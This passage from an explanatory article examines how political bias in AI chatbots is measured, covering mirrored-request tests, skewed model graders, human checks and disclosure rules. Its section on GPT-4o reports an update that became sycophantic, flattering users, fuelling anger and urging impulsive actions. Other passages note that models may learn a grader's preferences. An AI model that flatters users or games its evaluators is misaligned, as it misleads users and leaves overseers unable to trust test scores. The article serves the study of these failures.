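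OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, up to a tenth of those could show bias without the overall rate exceeding 0.01%.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of mirrored requests, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' approach to healthcare and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. A model counts as even-handed on a pair if it helps equally well with both requests, with similar depth and evidence. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the answers.

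| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic notes that these prompts can make an appreciable difference. Claude's prompt includes an instruction to be balanced. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 94.5% in April 2026, according to *Section 8*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's report on that model.

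Grok can be 96% even-handed and also look further left to Americans than its rivals because the two tests measure different things. An assistant might write equally good essays for and against a carbon tax on request, but argue only in favour when asked whether the country should have one. It would pass Anthropic's test on that topic and fail the Post's. Someone who wanted help expressing a view they already held would find this assistant fair, but someone still undecided would not.

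Longer conversations can reverse a ranking. The company Vetto had a model play the user in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, and a panel of four models judged whether each assistant stayed neutral. Grok 4.3 passed most often, at 72%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro least often, at 30%. The Post had tested the same two models and found Gemini by far the most balanced. A claim that an assistant is neutral means little unless it specifies the kind of request and the standard used.

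### When a language model grades neutrality

OpenAI, Anthropic and Vetto all use language models as graders, which makes their results partly circular. Suppose an assistant's answers are ten points left of centre. If the grader also places the centre ten points too far left, the test will show no bias. If it places the centre ten points too far right, the test will show twice the real lean. The developer cannot tell from the score alone whether the assistant or the grader is off.

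Researchers can check a grader for political bias by giving it an answer whose position is already known. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) did this before using three judges (versions of Grok, GPT and Claude) to score eight models in political role-play. Its scale runs from −100, entirely right-leaning, to 100, entirely left-leaning. A clearly left-leaning control answer scored 50 on average and a clearly right-leaning one −62. A deliberately balanced answer scored 15.5, when it should have been close to zero.

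The three judges gave the balanced answer almost the same score, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Khetan and Khetan had picked judges from different parts of the political range they observed, so that one judge's lean would offset another's. But the judges shared the same error on this answer, so their errors did not offset each other.

Much of the error may come from the scoring key, though. The judges rated ten traits from 0 to 20, and the key counts five as left-leaning and five as right-leaning. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts towards the left and "moral certainty" towards the right. A balanced answer is almost bound to show a lot of nuance and little certainty. If an impartial judge gave it 18 for nuance, 5 for certainty and the midpoint of 10 for everything else, the formula would produce

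$$0.875 \times (18 - 10) - 1.0 \times (5 - 10) = 12$$

That accounts for most of the 15.5 points, even if the judge has no political lean. The control answer shows that the instrument as a whole is off-centre, but not which part causes this.

The offset matters for the main results. One of the paper's tables puts the average scores of every model except Grok between 25 and 39, and another puts them between 14 and 28. Measured from the balanced answer instead of from zero, the first range becomes roughly 9 to 23 and the second −1 to 12. Most of the models still come out left of the balanced answer, but by much less. (The paper also gives several different averages for Grok, all of them right of zero.)

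These judges mistook neutral answers for left-leaning ones, the opposite of the error people often expect from a left-leaning grader. A developer who trained an assistant until they scored it at zero would therefore push it to the right of the balanced answer. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models also often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models recognised far-left articles more often than far-right ones (19% against 2%), but did badly on both.

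With mirrored requests, the grader only compares two answers, so it doesn't have to locate the centre. But it still has to judge whether their evidence is equally strong. A grader that rates one side's arguments too highly would mark equally good answers as uneven, and might mark a pair as even when the other side's answer was better.

Anthropic checked its results with other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models are more consistent than humans. They are, but graders that miss the same things would also agree with each other. The disagreements are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest gap concerned Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only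 that the issue was complex, and Claude did not. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether such an answer counts as helpful.

The grader may also be related to the model it grades. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a small Llama model on politically slanted articles written by one Claude model, then used another Claude model to grade the Llama model's even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs. Their method raised the score from 50% to 65%, but they treat this as evidence only of the direction of the effect, not its size, because the grader may have favoured the style of another Claude model.

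### What a human check has to include

Comparing a grader with people can remove the circularity, but the usual comparison misses the most important error. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used three models to place answers on a scale from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right). Three volunteers from the researchers' lab rated 100 of the answers, and their averages correlated at 0.63 with the models' averages. This is a reasonable result for a hard test, since the researchers had chosen the condition in which the models agreed least.

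The correlation would still have been 0.63 if the models had placed all 100 answers a full point too far left, because moving every score by the same amount does not change a correlation. To detect such a shift, a researcher also has to compare the models' average scores with those of human raters sampled from the public whose centre is in question, and the raters here were three members of one laboratory.

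The study by Westwood and colleagues does supply it, at least for Americans. Hall reports that models' grades of political bias often differ from the public's and argues that companies should not grade themselves. Large surveys are too expensive to repeat for every release, so Hall suggests regular surveys of small groups. A developer could combine the survey results with a model's grades, using the same correction that turns a biased judge's average into an accurate one.

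### GPT-4o and the users' ratings

Human ratings can also mislead training, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On April 25 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that the new version was sycophantic, not only flattering users but also validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

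OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it noted that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but the company concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen without anyone choosing it. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer one point higher than a flattering one, while users rate the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. The frank answer scores about 0.17 points higher overall if user ratings make up a third of the total reward, but the flattering answer scores 0.25 points higher if they make up half.

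OpenAI released the update after its automatic evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward, since both measured whether people liked the answers.

OpenAI attributes the episode to the mixture of rewards, including one supplied by people, so it can be explained without simulated annotators. A developer who replaced AI feedback with users' ratings could easily make an assistant worse.

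### Why a lean does not reveal its source

Suppose an assistant gives the left-leaning of two answers 80% of the time. Under the training formula with β = 5, very different combinations of base odds and label odds lead to the same assistant:

| Left-leaning share before reward training | Share of labels favouring the left-leaning answer | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% |
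| 90% | 46% | 80% |

In the first row, the labels caused the lean. In the second they were neutral, and in the last they favoured the right and reduced an existing lean. Someone who sees only the finished assistant cannot tell these cases apart. Even if the labels did lean left, they could have come from people, models or both.

Experts quoted by Rzeczpospolita offer other explanations. Aleksandra Przegalińska points to progressive academic writing in the training text, the culture of the technology centres where alignment teams work, and safety training that may teach models to avoid positions people consider conservative. Alina Landowska argues that when a chatbot designed to be conservative still uses left-leaning arguments, the patterns in its training text may outweigh its instructions. This is plausible, and reward models can also inherit values from their base models, but Arya's answers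 would look the same if a left-leaning judge had labelled its preference data.

Written rules and system prompts also make test results harder to interpret. Since early 2024 Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers close to a set of written traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. In its account of the test, Anthropic quotes the traits but does not say who or what judges how close an answer comes to them. OpenAI writes that it built its political evaluation to both test and train its models. If the same grader is used for training and testing, a better score may partly mean that the model has learned the grader's preferences.

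Outsiders can infer little about why a deployed assistant has changed. For example, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes Grok as the one mainstream chatbot that had evolved significantly with the politics of Washington, but new training data, new labels, a new system prompt or some combination of these could have caused that change.

Developers rarely publish the details that would settle such questions. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did not disclose the training data and methods for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 when it released them in June 2026. Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses the November system card's account of training under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

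### Disclosures that would allow attribution

To trace a lean to simulated annotators, an outsider would need to know:

- how the model answered the same political questions before post-training and after each stage of it
- what share of the example answers and preference labels came from people and what share from models, with the names and versions of those models
- how the developer recruited, screened and instructed its human annotators, and how they compare with the public
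- the prompts and written principles given to simulated annotators, and whether they could declare a tie
- which model the reward model started from, and how much weight each reward carried, including users' ratings
- the system prompt in use during the test, and the results without it

Test results from after each stage of training would be the most useful, because a political lean that appears only when training on preference labels begins cannot have come from the base model's answers alone. A sample of the political labels would then show whether they favoured one side, though the reward model could still have added a lean of its own. The best evidence would come from testing two copies of an assistant that differ only in who labelled the political comparisons, but only a developer can afford to train those at full scale.

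American law requires much less. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, so it affects developers through government contracts (Fortune, 2025). A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and the order discourages agencies from demanding model weights. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025 requires at least an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, instructions for users and a way to report bad outputs. A company could provide all of these without disclosing who or what labelled its training data.
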